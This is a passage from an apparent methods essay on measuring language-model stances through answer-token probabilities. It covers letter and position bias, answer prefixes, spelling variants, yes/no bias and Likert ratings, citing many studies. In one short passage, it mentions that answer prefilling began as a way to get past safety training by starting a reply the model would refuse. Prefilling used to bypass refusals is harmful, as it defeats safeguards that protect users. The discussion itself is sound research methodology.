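| B. Agree, A. Disagree | $c - \ell + q$ | 0.32 |
| B. Disagree, A. Agree | $c + \ell - q$ | 0.82 |

The mean of the four values is $c$, here 0.57. The letter bias $\ell$ is half the difference between the average when Agree is labelled A and the average when it is labelled B, here 0.30. The position bias $q$ is half the difference between the average when Agree is listed first and the average when it is listed second, here 0.05. The bias in this example therefore comes mostly from the letter. However, a list that starts with B is unusual, and Zheng and colleagues warn that unnatural labelling may affect a model's answers.

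If a researcher only wants the stance score, two orders are enough because both biases cancel, but $b$ is still worth reporting. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) similarly pools the two letter assignments with equal weight and keeps the results for each assignment as a check on letter effects.

### How large is letter bias?

Two studies from 2023 showed that letter bias was common in models that are now old. In one of them, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, about things such as a person's sex and health insurance. All the models had a substantial bias towards A, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When they averaged each model's probabilities over the possible orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers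 were close to uniform on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to those of the American population. Even for GPT-4, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census than to uniform.

This result casts doubt on one finding by Santurkar and colleagues, that base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these groups' answers in the same polls were also the closest to random, so a model that answered at random would appear to represent them best.

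The researchers found the same pattern of uniform answers on about 1,500 opinion-poll questions, so it isn't limited to questions about sex or health insurance. Uniform answers to those are unsurprising, since a model has neither. But the pattern is weak evidence that the smallest models had no leaning, because the researchers averaged probabilities instead of log-odds, which makes any model heavily biased toward one position look neutral. For example, a model with $d_1 = 4.5$ and $d_2 = 3.5$ picks A almost every time in both orders, as a model in position lock would, and its average probability of Agree is 0.51. Its content score is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62.

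In the experiment with all four arrangements, letter bias was more common than position bias, and usually stronger in the smaller models. The researchers suspected that models give A more probability because it is also a common first word in English sentences. They replaced B with I, which starts sentences even more often, and the small models then favoured I. Labels such as R, S and N reduced letter bias somewhat but increased position bias, so counterbalancing is still needed with unusual letters.

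Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on tests with right answers. When they moved every correct answer to option A, LLaMA-30B's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from 53.1% to 68.2%. When they moved every correct answer to D, the score fell to 41.2%. They then compared two changes to the prompt, measuring bias by how much a model's success rate varied with the letter of the correct answer (the standard deviation across letters). GPT-3.5's bias was 5.5 points with the usual prompt, 5.1 when the letters were shuffled so that any letter could come first, and 1.0 when the letters were removed. Telling the model that the options were in random order didn't help.

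They concluded that letter bias was the main cause and that position bias varied irregularly from model to model. But for the open models, removing the letters also meant scoring the full text of each option, so the comparison changed both the prompt and how the answer was measured. They advised against removing letters because it usually lowered accuracy.

They proposed instead to estimate the bias by averaging over option orders on a small sample of questions, then subtract it from the results on the rest. This saves a lot of computing with four or five options. With two, running every item in both orders takes only twice the computing and doesn't assume that the bias is the same on every item. A researcher who uses the shortcut to study fine-tuning has to estimate the bias again for the fine-tuned model, since training may have changed it.

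Opinion items have no right answers, so we can't use accuracy to decide whether to keep the letters. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, measured consistency instead. They took 1,235 subjective questions from the polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and gave each one five reworded answer scales and six orders of the options. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open-weight models. The base models were unstable, and sometimes completely reversed their answers to the same question. Instruction tuning halved the variation. For instruction-tuned models with the options in random order, removing the labels made answers more consistent. The researchers attribute this to conflicts in matching labels to options, which disappear without labels. Greater consistency makes unlabelled options attractive for comparing models, but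 it doesn't show that the answers are unbiased.

### When the first token isn't the answer

Using letter log-probabilities assumes the model is about to answer with a letter. An instruction-tuned model may instead start with "Sure" or a refusal. The letters still have probabilities, but those describe a reply the model would rarely write.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the answer in a model's full written reply. The study gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions, each with its options in ten different orders, and extracted the written answers with a trained classifier that was 99% accurate. The letter and the written answer disagreed up to 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but only 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Refusals caused much of the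 disagreement, with the 7-billion version refusing about half the questions, but many mismatches did not involve a refusal.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma 7B and concentrated on MMLU. The rates from the two papers on that test are:

| Model | First token and written answer differ |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% |
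| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% |

The written answers were also usually better than the first-token answers. On MMLU, Gemma 7B scored 50.8% by its written answers and 30.2% by its first tokens. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, option order affected the written answers less than the first-token answers, even with the correction of Zheng and colleagues. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which had few mismatches, the two methods were about equally robust. Correcting for letter bias is therefore not enough when a model seldom starts its answer with a letter.

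In *My Answer is C*, telling models to start with a single letter reduced mismatches for five of the six models but didn't eliminate them. Adding an example of the format, which ended with "Answer: C", made the problem worse. Llama 2 70B then gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, though its written answers were much more evenly spread. A researcher who used that prompt before and after fine-tuning might mistake a change in how closely the model copies examples for a change in stance.

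### Checking the answer mass and adding a prefix

The simplest check is the answer mass, the total probability of the letters before rescaling. Santurkar and colleagues reported that their models gave the letters at least 30% on average, and much more after training on human feedback. At 30%, most replies would start with something else, though they considered this level reasonable. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) points out that an abstaining reply, such as one beginning "As an LLM I cannot", can be far more probable than both letters.

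A high answer mass is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the more probable letter matches the answer in the full reply. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". Its first token counts towards option A, though "A" is only an article here. Comparing the more probable letter with the answers in a sample of full replies would expose this problem.

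Cappelletti and colleagues tested a remedy called an *answer prefix*. The researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and reads the probabilities of the next token. Across 14 tests with right answers, this raised the average accuracy of eight instruction-tuned models by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, and its score on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. A direct instruction in the prompt had already raised that score to 70.2%, so most of the improvement didn't require a prefix. On a test of moral decisions, the prefix lowered Gemma 7B's score from 77.5% to 64.3%.

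On political questions the evidence is less encouraging. Ahnert and colleagues tried a prefix with Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, which had to predict how particular survey respondents had answered. Compared with plain first-token probabilities, the prefix significantly improved the predictions on one of four surveys, worsened them on another, and made no significant difference on the other two. They also measured whether a model gave the same answers with and without letters and with the options reversed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters:

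| Method | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities after a prefix | 0.32 |
| First token restricted to valid options | 0.53 |
| Generated choice restricted to valid options | 0.74 |
| Free reply, classified afterwards | 0.76 |

These results concern predictions about people, so they don't directly show how well a prefix measures a model's own stance. They do show that much of the sensitivity to format remains when the model is made to start with an answer. A prefix can also hide a refusal. The technique began as a way to get around safety training by starting a reply that the model would otherwise have refused to write. On the voting-age item, it could produce a confident score from a model that would have declined to answer.

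The published mismatch rates come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, and newer models may follow a single-letter instruction more reliably. Their first tokens can still be a problem. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) reports that replies to maths problems usually began with a word such as "First" or "Let". The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B put most of its probability on one such opener, unlike its base model. Reinforcement learning on maths problems made the favourite opener steadily more probable, although the opener had little to do with whether the answer was correct. The prompts didn't ask for a letter, so these results don't show how often the models would disobey such a request. But fine-tuning can change how a reply begins without changing its conclusion, so a researcher should compare the answer mass before and after training.

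Reasoning models raise a further difficulty because they answer only after a passage of reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues read the letters' probabilities at the first token after that passage, and found that methods based on token probabilities often gave invalid responses with these models. Even when the response is valid, the probabilities depend on the reasoning the model wrote in that run. The model might give Agree a probability of 0.99 after one passage and Disagree a probability of 0.99 after the next. The researcher therefore has to sample many passages and average the results, which brings back much of the sampling error that reading the probabilities was meant to avoid.

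## What do the probabilities of the answer words measure?

The bare-token read-out avoids letter bias because its prompt has no option letters. The researcher asks the voting-age question, ends the prompt where the answer should begin, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The method works with any pair of words. If the question is which of two politicians has the better policy on voting, the score is the log-odds of one surname over the other.

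Answer-word probabilities can also be measured in base models, which may ignore an instruction to reply with a letter. The researcher writes an unfinished text whose next word should be the answer. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about someone drawing a marble from a bag, stopped before the colour, and added up the probabilities of the two colours in the bag. This total averaged between 0.30 and 0.54 in eight base models, and between 0.54 and 1.00 in their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers suggested that asking how a model divides its probability between the answers only makes sense when the total is high, for example above 0.75, a level no base model reached on the marble sentences.

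Log-odds between two very improbable words can still be informative. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a software library that prompts a model to say whether its own answer is true and uses the log-probability of "True" as the score. In three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most about one in eight billion on MMLU questions, because the models were about to write a letter instead. The library's score distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. But the log-odds of "True" against "False" at the same position ranked a right answer above a wrong one 66% of the time on MMLU and 86% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Chance is 50% on both.

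The same remedy failed in Guo and colleagues' main experiment, which quoted an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right. The Qwen3 models answered the quoted question first. Comparing the five permitted forecasts with one another at that position gave 49%, no better than chance. Adding an answer prefix raised this to 62%. A low answer mass is therefore a warning, and only an outside check can show whether the log-odds mean anything. Stance items have no right answers to check against. A researcher who quotes a poll question with its original instructions and then asks for Yes or No risks the same failure.

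Without letters, the answer words themselves become a source of bias. One word may be more common than the other, suit a more formal style, or be more probable whatever the question. In the marble experiment, GPT-4o mini often chose the first colour in the prompt and Llama 3.1 8B the second, and their choices also depended on which colours were used. The size of the log-odds can also mislead. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, a log-odds of 5.8, although the two colours were almost equally likely.

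### Which spellings to count

The bare-token formula adds up the probabilities of each answer word's variants, which can differ in capitalization or in whether they start with a space, so the researcher has to decide which variants to count. The system described in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which spots false statements about images, adds up the probabilities of five forms of "True" and the same five of "False".

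Leaving out spelling variants can reverse a score. Suppose a model gives "Yes" and "yes" a probability of 0.25 each on the voting-age item, "No" 0.40, and other spellings almost none. Counting only "Yes" and "No" puts no ahead, 0.40 to 0.25, while including "yes" puts yes ahead, 0.50 to 0.40.

| Rule | Yes | No | Log-odds of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the variants | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Use the most probable variant | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.47 |

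At temperature 0, also called *greedy generation*, the model answers "No" every time. At temperature 1 it answers "Yes" in one spelling or the other 50% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. At a temperature of $T$, each probability becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so the two answers are equally common when

$$2 \times 0.25^{1/T} = 0.40^{1/T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\log 1.6}{\log 2} \approx 0.68$$

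Below that temperature, "No" is more common. A summed score and replies sampled at a low temperature can therefore favor opposite answers, even though the model has no bias towards either word. Summing is usually better for measuring stance, because capitalizing a word doesn't change the opinion it expresses, and fine-tuning can move probability from one spelling to another.

Summing the probabilities of a word's forms can count the same token twice, because two forms may start with the same token. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) avoids this by looking up the first token of four forms of each word and counting each distinct token only once. As with letters, the sum measures only how the reply begins. "No" can begin "No simple answer exists", which isn't opposition to votes at 16. No list of spellings will include every way of agreeing either,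 so if fine-tuning makes a model chattier, "Yes" may lose probability to "Absolutely" while the model's support stays the same.

### Answers of more than one token

Some answer words consist of several tokens. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had Llama-family models label claims as SUPPORTS or REFUTES. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits the first label into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and the second into "REF" and "UTES". Reading only the first token would be a mistake, because "S" could also begin other words. The probability of a whole label $y$ after the prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated with the earlier tokens in place, so the log-probabilities add up:

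$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This calculation is necessary when labels share a first token. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) asked models to rate health claims on a seven-label scale that included "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree". Suppose a model gives "Strongly" a probability of 0.30 on the voting-age item and, after that token, gives "Agree" 0.80 and "Disagree" 0.20. If we use only the first token, both labels have a probability of 0.30 and the log-odds are 0, whatever the model's stance. If we include the second token, the labels have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.06 and the log-odds are 1.39. Guo and colleagues point out that a high answer mass does not rule out this error.

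Labels that look distinct can still share a first token. When some tokenizers are given a number such as 10 or 30 on its own, the first token they return is a space marker, which is the same for every number. In Phi-3, the five permitted forecasts shared a first token for the whole experiment. The safe procedure is to tokenize each label as a continuation of the actual prompt and check that the first tokens differ.

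Reading labels token by token can also give a different answer from the one the model writes. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared each model's most probable rating with the rating it wrote at temperature 0. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating on 95% to 99% of items, but an OLMo model did so on as few as 58% of items for one question. This is partly because greedy generation chooses the first token without looking ahead. For example, 50 may be the most probable rating, but "6" will be the more probable first token if 60, 65 and 68 together are more probable than all the ratings that start with 5.

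*Length normalisation* tries to offset the disadvantage of longer answers by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. It helps when answers are whole sentences, but it can distort the comparison of short labels, because the later tokens of a single word are almost certain once the first has appeared. Take these invented probabilities:

| | First token | Sum of log-probabilities | Probability of label | Sum divided by length |
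|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS (3 tokens) | 0.42 | −0.89 | 0.41 | −0.296 |
| REFUTES (2 tokens) | 0.55 | −0.61 | 0.54 | −0.304 |

The model would write REFUTES more often, but after length normalisation SUPPORTS scores higher. The extra token in SUPPORTS lowers its summed log-probability by only about 0.01, so there is hardly any length penalty to remove, and dividing by three instead of two gives SUPPORTS an advantage. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, faced a similar choice with verbs such as "admire" (one token) and "admires" (two). They used the plain sum and ran the normalised version as a separate check.

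### Correcting for how common a word is

The researchers in that study followed small models through training. At first, the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject of the sentence, because "is" is more common. Later they learned to match the verb to the nearest noun, and later still to the subject. A fully trained model can draw on much more than word frequency, but if it doesn't clearly favor one answer to an item, the frequency of the answer words may still influence the score.

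*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in which different ways of expressing the same answer compete for probability, because a model spreads its probability over every possible text. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the researcher replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability. The model still gives the right country more probability overall, but most of it is on strings that the researcher isn't counting.

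Their solution was to compare each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt, usually the last few words of the question's template. They call the logarithm of this ratio *domain conditional pointwise mutual information*. For a Yes-or-No item, the corrected stance score is the ordinary log-odds minus the log-odds after the neutral prompt:

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{item})}{p(\text{No} \mid \text{item})} - \log\frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{neutral})}{p(\text{No} \mid \text{neutral})}$$

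The researcher has to recalculate the second term after fine-tuning. Suppose training raises the bare-token score on the voting age from −0.9 to −0.3, and also raises the log-odds after the neutral prompt from −0.5 to 0.1. The corrected score is −0.4 both before and after training, so the apparent growth in support for votes at 16 was a general shift towards "Yes".

A test in the same paper shows that such a default can be strong and can change with model size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers also scored GPT-3 using only the neutral prompt, which makes a model give the same word every time. The versions with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters got 62.2% right, and those with 6.7 and 175 billion got 37.8%. These figures add up to 100%, so the two pairs of models had opposite default words. With the passages included, the largest model scored 62.5%, barely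 above the 62.2% it would have got by always giving the more common answer.

The correction depends on the choice of neutral prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that a word's probability with no context at all varied greatly, so they kept a few words of the template. The choice is harder for stance items because the neutral prompt can itself favour one answer. If the researcher replaces the statement about the voting age with "N/A", the model may answer "No" because there is nothing to agree with, and the correction would then push every real item towards support.

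Surface-form competition has become less of a concern for single answer words because instruction-tuned models put most of their probability on the words that the prompt names, as the marble experiment showed. This leaves little for synonyms. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* proposed avoiding the competition by listing the options and reading the probability of a symbol. But this brings back the problem that the bare-token read-out was meant to remove, which is that a model may prefer a letter regardless of the option it labels. Guo and colleagues note that the same paper shows GPT-3 giving its highest probability to A in both orders of one list.

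### The pull towards "no"

A model may also favour "yes" or "no" for reasons that have little to do with frequency. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured this in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some at several levels of reasoning. The main analysis used 18 moral dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for the greater good. Huang sampled about 1.35 million replies at temperature 1, so the results are shares of replies, not log-probabilities.

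The design is *crossed*, meaning that it varies each factor independently of the others. One factor is the verb. Half the questions ask whether the model approves of an action, and the other half ask whether it opposes the same action. The second factor is whether the prompt prints "yes" or "no" first. If $y_a$ is the share of "yes" answers to the approve question and $y_o$ the share to the oppose question, a model that treats the two as opposites should have shares that add up to 1. The bias is the amount by which they don't:

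$$b = y_a + y_o - 1$$

The bias runs from −1, when the model answers "no" to everything, to 1, when it answers "yes" to everything. Half the sum of the biases in the two printed orders gives the model's pull towards a word, and half their difference gives its pull towards a position. A negative value means a pull towards "no" in the first case and towards the last-printed word in the second.

Another set of questions had the model answer with A for yes and B for no, or the reverse, and also swapped the order of these labels. This separates a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative answer. If the model still prefers the affirmative answer, Huang calls this *verdict attachment*.

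| Model, reasoning off | Bias with "yes" printed first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The average share of "yes" answers is $(1+b)/2$, so Sonnet 4.5 said "yes" about 5% of the time when "yes" came first and about 25% when "no" did. For Haiku 4.5 the shares were 13% and about 47%. The two Claude models gave fewer usable sets of answers than planned, but the effects are large. Asking either model about claims without also asking about their opposites would suggest that it rejects nearly everything, when it would often reject the opposites as well. Both Gemini models showed the reverse position effect on the same questions, favouring the first-printed word.

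Luna shows the opposite pattern, with almost no bias towards a word but a strong preference for the affirmative answer under neutral labels. This result is less secure. When the study replaced the approve and oppose questions with questions about two opposite courses of action, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the uncertainty intervals included zero. Much of the original effect may have come from the verbs "approve" and "oppose".

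Reasoning reduced the largest biases but didn't remove every kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall bias moved towards zero by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02, but the bias towards a particular word remained.

Huang gives two reasons to doubt that a model answering "no" to both questions is simply neutral. First, when the models could state a decision in their own words, they committed to one course in 97.5% of replies. Second, the pull toward "no" largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". After the study averaged out the biases, the stance measured by the yes-or-no questions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stance in the free replies.

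The same averaging works on log-odds, in the way that swapping the order separates a leaning from a letter bias. Let $L_a$ be the log-odds of Yes when the question is whether the model approves of lowering the voting age, and $L_o$ the log-odds when it is whether the model opposes it. If the stance $s$ and the pull towards Yes $w$ add together, then

$$s = \frac{L_a - L_o}{2}, \qquad w = \frac{L_a + L_o}{2}$$

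With $L_a = -0.9$ and $L_o = -1.7$, the stance is 0.4 and the pull is −1.3. The approve question alone would have shown opposition to votes at 16, but the pair shows mild support. In the study, the bias vanished on dilemmas where a model was decided, because both shares were saturated near 0 or 1. Unlike sampled answers, log-odds could still show the pull on those items and any change in it after fine-tuning.

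### Scoring whole answers

The researcher can also compare complete sentences, such as "I support lowering the voting age to 16" and "I oppose lowering the voting age to 16". *JET* (2026) uses this method to choose between candidate answers. The program gives the model each sentence and reads the probability of every token given the ones before it, without sampling any text. The score is the difference between the two sentences' summed log-probabilities, as in the formula for labels of several tokens.

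This read-out doesn't use Yes or No, so it avoids any bias towards either word. However, although the two sentences above differ in only one word, every later token also affects the score. If "lowering" has a probability of 0.30 after "I support" and 0.45 after "I oppose", that token alone changes the log-odds by −0.41, even though the verb has already expressed the stance. There are also many more ways to phrase a sentence than to spell "Yes", so surface-form competition is worse.

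Length normalisation and the neutral-prompt correction were both designed for candidates like these. Holtzman and colleagues compared them on tests with right answers. For the largest GPT-3 model, the percentages correct included:

| Test | Plain probability | Length-normalised | Corrected by neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
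| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |

No single rule is best on every test, even between two tests of school science, OpenBookQA and ARC Easy. The neutral-prompt correction did best on most of the tests in the paper, but a researcher measuring stance cannot use accuracy to tell which of those two tests the voting-age item resembles. A researcher who tried all three rules before picking one could choose the rule that gave the result they preferred.

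The best-known argument for measuring sentence probabilities comes from linguistics. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested six models with two methods. The direct method compared the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The prompted method asked the model which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was good English. The direct method generally did as well or better, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. A model can therefore fail a question about a grammatical rule even though its probabilities follow that rule. Shortly before the paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped returning the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models, so the direct method could no longer be used on that model.

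This argument supports the bare-token read-out less than it may seem to. "Do you agree? Answer Yes or No" is itself a prompted judgement in the sense of Hu and Levy, who read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in one of their prompted conditions. The direct counterpart for stance would be to compare the probabilities of whole statements, without asking a question. That makes sense for grammar, because people mostly write well-formed sentences, but it's much less clear that it makes sense for opinions. A base model may give "The voting age should be lowered to 16" a higher probability than "The voting age should stay at 18" because campaigners for change write more about the subject than people content with the law. The comparison would then measure how often people put each view in writing, which could differ from the side the model takes when asked.

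## What do Likert ratings measure?

Yes-or-No log-odds show which answer a model prefers, but a Likert rating can also separate mild support from strong support. One model might be almost certain to rate the voting-age item 4 ("agree") and another almost certain to rate it 5 ("strongly agree"). Both would probably answer "Yes" nearly every time, so their log-odds could be identical. A Likert scale with an odd number of points also has a midpoint, which lets the model take neither side.

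A mean rating at the midpoint is ambiguous. On the five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 has a stance score of 0, but so does a model that takes a strong position in every reply, answering 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Researchers should report how often the model gave each rating as well as the mean.

### Three ways to score a rating

The simplest method is to take a single rating, usually at temperature 0, where the reply is the most probable digit. A researcher can also sample many ratings and average them, or read the probabilities of the digits as the next token and calculate the *probability-weighted mean*:

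$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5} r\,p(r)}{\sum_{r=1}^{5} p(r)}$$

The denominator is the answer mass, here the total probability of the five digits.

Suppose that on the voting-age item the starting model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.06, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.14. With 20 samples from each model, the results might be as follows, with stance scores in brackets:

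| | Single rating | Mean of 20 samples | Probability-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4 (0.50) | 3.25 (0.13) | 3.35 (0.18) |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 (0.00) | 3.45 (0.23) | 3.54 (0.27) |

The single rating suggests that the model no longer supports votes at 16, while the two means suggest that its support has grown. They differ because the single rating shows only the most probable digit, and 3 is now slightly more probable than 4. The means also reflect the rest of the distribution, in which the fine-tuned model gives fewer low ratings and more 5s.

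The sampled mean moved in the right direction here partly by luck. With these probabilities, a researcher would need about 390 samples from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.19-point difference, whereas computing the probability-weighted mean takes only one pass of each model.

The sampled mean also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, it approaches the probability-weighted mean as the number of samples grows. At 0.8, which Huang and colleagues used for their political statements, the starting model's mean would approach 3.41 instead of 3.35, because a lower temperature favours the digits that are already probable. This difference is small. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant effect of temperature on the test scores of four small models, though it compared only two temperatures.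 The wording of the prompt did strongly affect the models' economic scores.

Temperature 0 is a more serious problem. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may only turn random variation into a fixed error on each question, which more samples can't average out.

### Favourite numbers and probability weighting

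The best evidence on how to score ratings comes from Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. They had five open-weight models rate American political texts from 1 to 9: survey answers for fear of immigration, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements in congressional hearings for grandstanding. Human readers had already compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers converted those comparisons into reference scores.

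The ratings clustered around a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either 1 or 8, although the reference scores were spread along the scale. The researchers suspect that training makes some numbers more probable than others, whatever the question. In Dolma, a large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, while "24 percent" or "26 percent" appears only about one million times.

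Using the probability-weighted mean instead of the most probable rating improved the results for almost every model on the advertisements and the hearings, and for most models on the immigration answers. It helped much less when a model put nearly all its probability on one digit. Without worked examples in the prompt, the weighted ratings from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both put the advertisements in almost the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with the reference scores. But Llama's typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with Qwen's 0.13, because Llama's ratings were still bunched together.

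The models in this study rated other people's texts rather than their own stance, and success meant matching human judgement closely. A stance item has no human reference score, so the study can't show that a weighted rating of the voting age is more valid than a single one. Weighting does make stance ratings more sensitive too, because a single rating discards the probabilities of four of the five digits. It still can't recover differences that the probabilities don't contain, and Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one answer to an opinion question.

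A researcher can check whether a model tends to return the same number whatever the item by plotting its ratings across many unrelated items, then repeating the items on a scale of a different length. If a model answers 8 to almost everything on a scale from 1 to 9, switching to a scale from 1 to 7 should show whether it was expressing fairly strong agreement or just returning a common number. Scales that go up to 10 can cause errors because some tokenizers split "10" into two tokens. If the first is "1", the strongest agreement may be counted as the strongest disagreement. Licht and colleagues stopped at 9 for this reason.

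Weighting also requires access to the probabilities. When the researchers repeated part of the study with GPT-4o, OpenAI returned only the 20 most probable tokens, and for more than 90% of the texts at least one of the nine digits was missing. The missing digits are improbable, so they barely affect the mean, but without them a researcher cannot detect small changes at the far end of the scale.

### Retreat to the midpoint

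A model may rate an item 3 because it finds the arguments balanced, or because 3 is a safe way to avoid the question. Huang and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in ratings of 239 policy statements. They counted a model as having a clear leaning on a statement only if the whole uncertainty interval around its stance score was more than 0.1 from zero. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had a clear leaning on almost every statement, but the 12-billion version had one on only slightly more than half. The larger Qwen3 model also had fewer clear leanings than the smaller one.

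The researchers suggest that larger models are less overconfident, which would make their neutral ratings more accurate. Training models to avoid political opinions could also make their ratings more neutral, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right. Huang and colleagues excluded unclear answers when they counted how often a model contradicted itself, so the larger models' lower rates of contradiction describe only the statements on which they took a side.

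Removing the midpoint can show whether a model that gives neutral ratings has a leaning. Suppose a model rates the voting-age item 3 in 90% of replies on the five-point scale. The researcher repeats the item with four points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If the replies now split evenly between agreement and disagreement, the model probably had no leaning. If nearly all of them are "agree", the model had a leaning that the five-point scale didn't reveal. The researcher should run the item with the four points listed in each direction, because a model without a leaning may choose an option for its position in the list.

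### Acquiescence and reverse wording

*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. If every statement in a questionnaire supports votes at 16, an acquiescent model will appear to support the policy. The standard test is to add a reverse-worded item, such as "The voting age should not be lowered to 16."

Let $r_f$ be the mean rating of the original statement and $r_n$ the mean rating of its negation. As with the approve and oppose questions, half the difference gives the leaning on the content, $c$. Half the sum, minus the midpoint, gives the pull towards agreement, $b$:

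$$c = \frac{r_f - r_n}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{r_f + r_n}{2} - 3$$

If a model rates the original statement 4.2 and its negation 3.4, then $c$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.8. The stance score is half the distance from the midpoint, so the original statement alone would give 0.6, while the pair gives $c/2$, or 0.2. Reversing the negation's rating (6 − 3.4 = 2.6) and averaging it with 4.2 gives the same score as the pair.

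Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this method to give 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality questionnaire, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire includes statements such as "I worry about things" and reverse-worded ones such as "I keep my cool". People who agreed more with the statements for a trait tended to agree less with the reverse-worded ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 across five traits. Among the models the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that agreed more with the statements also tended to agree more with the reverse-worded ones. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items.

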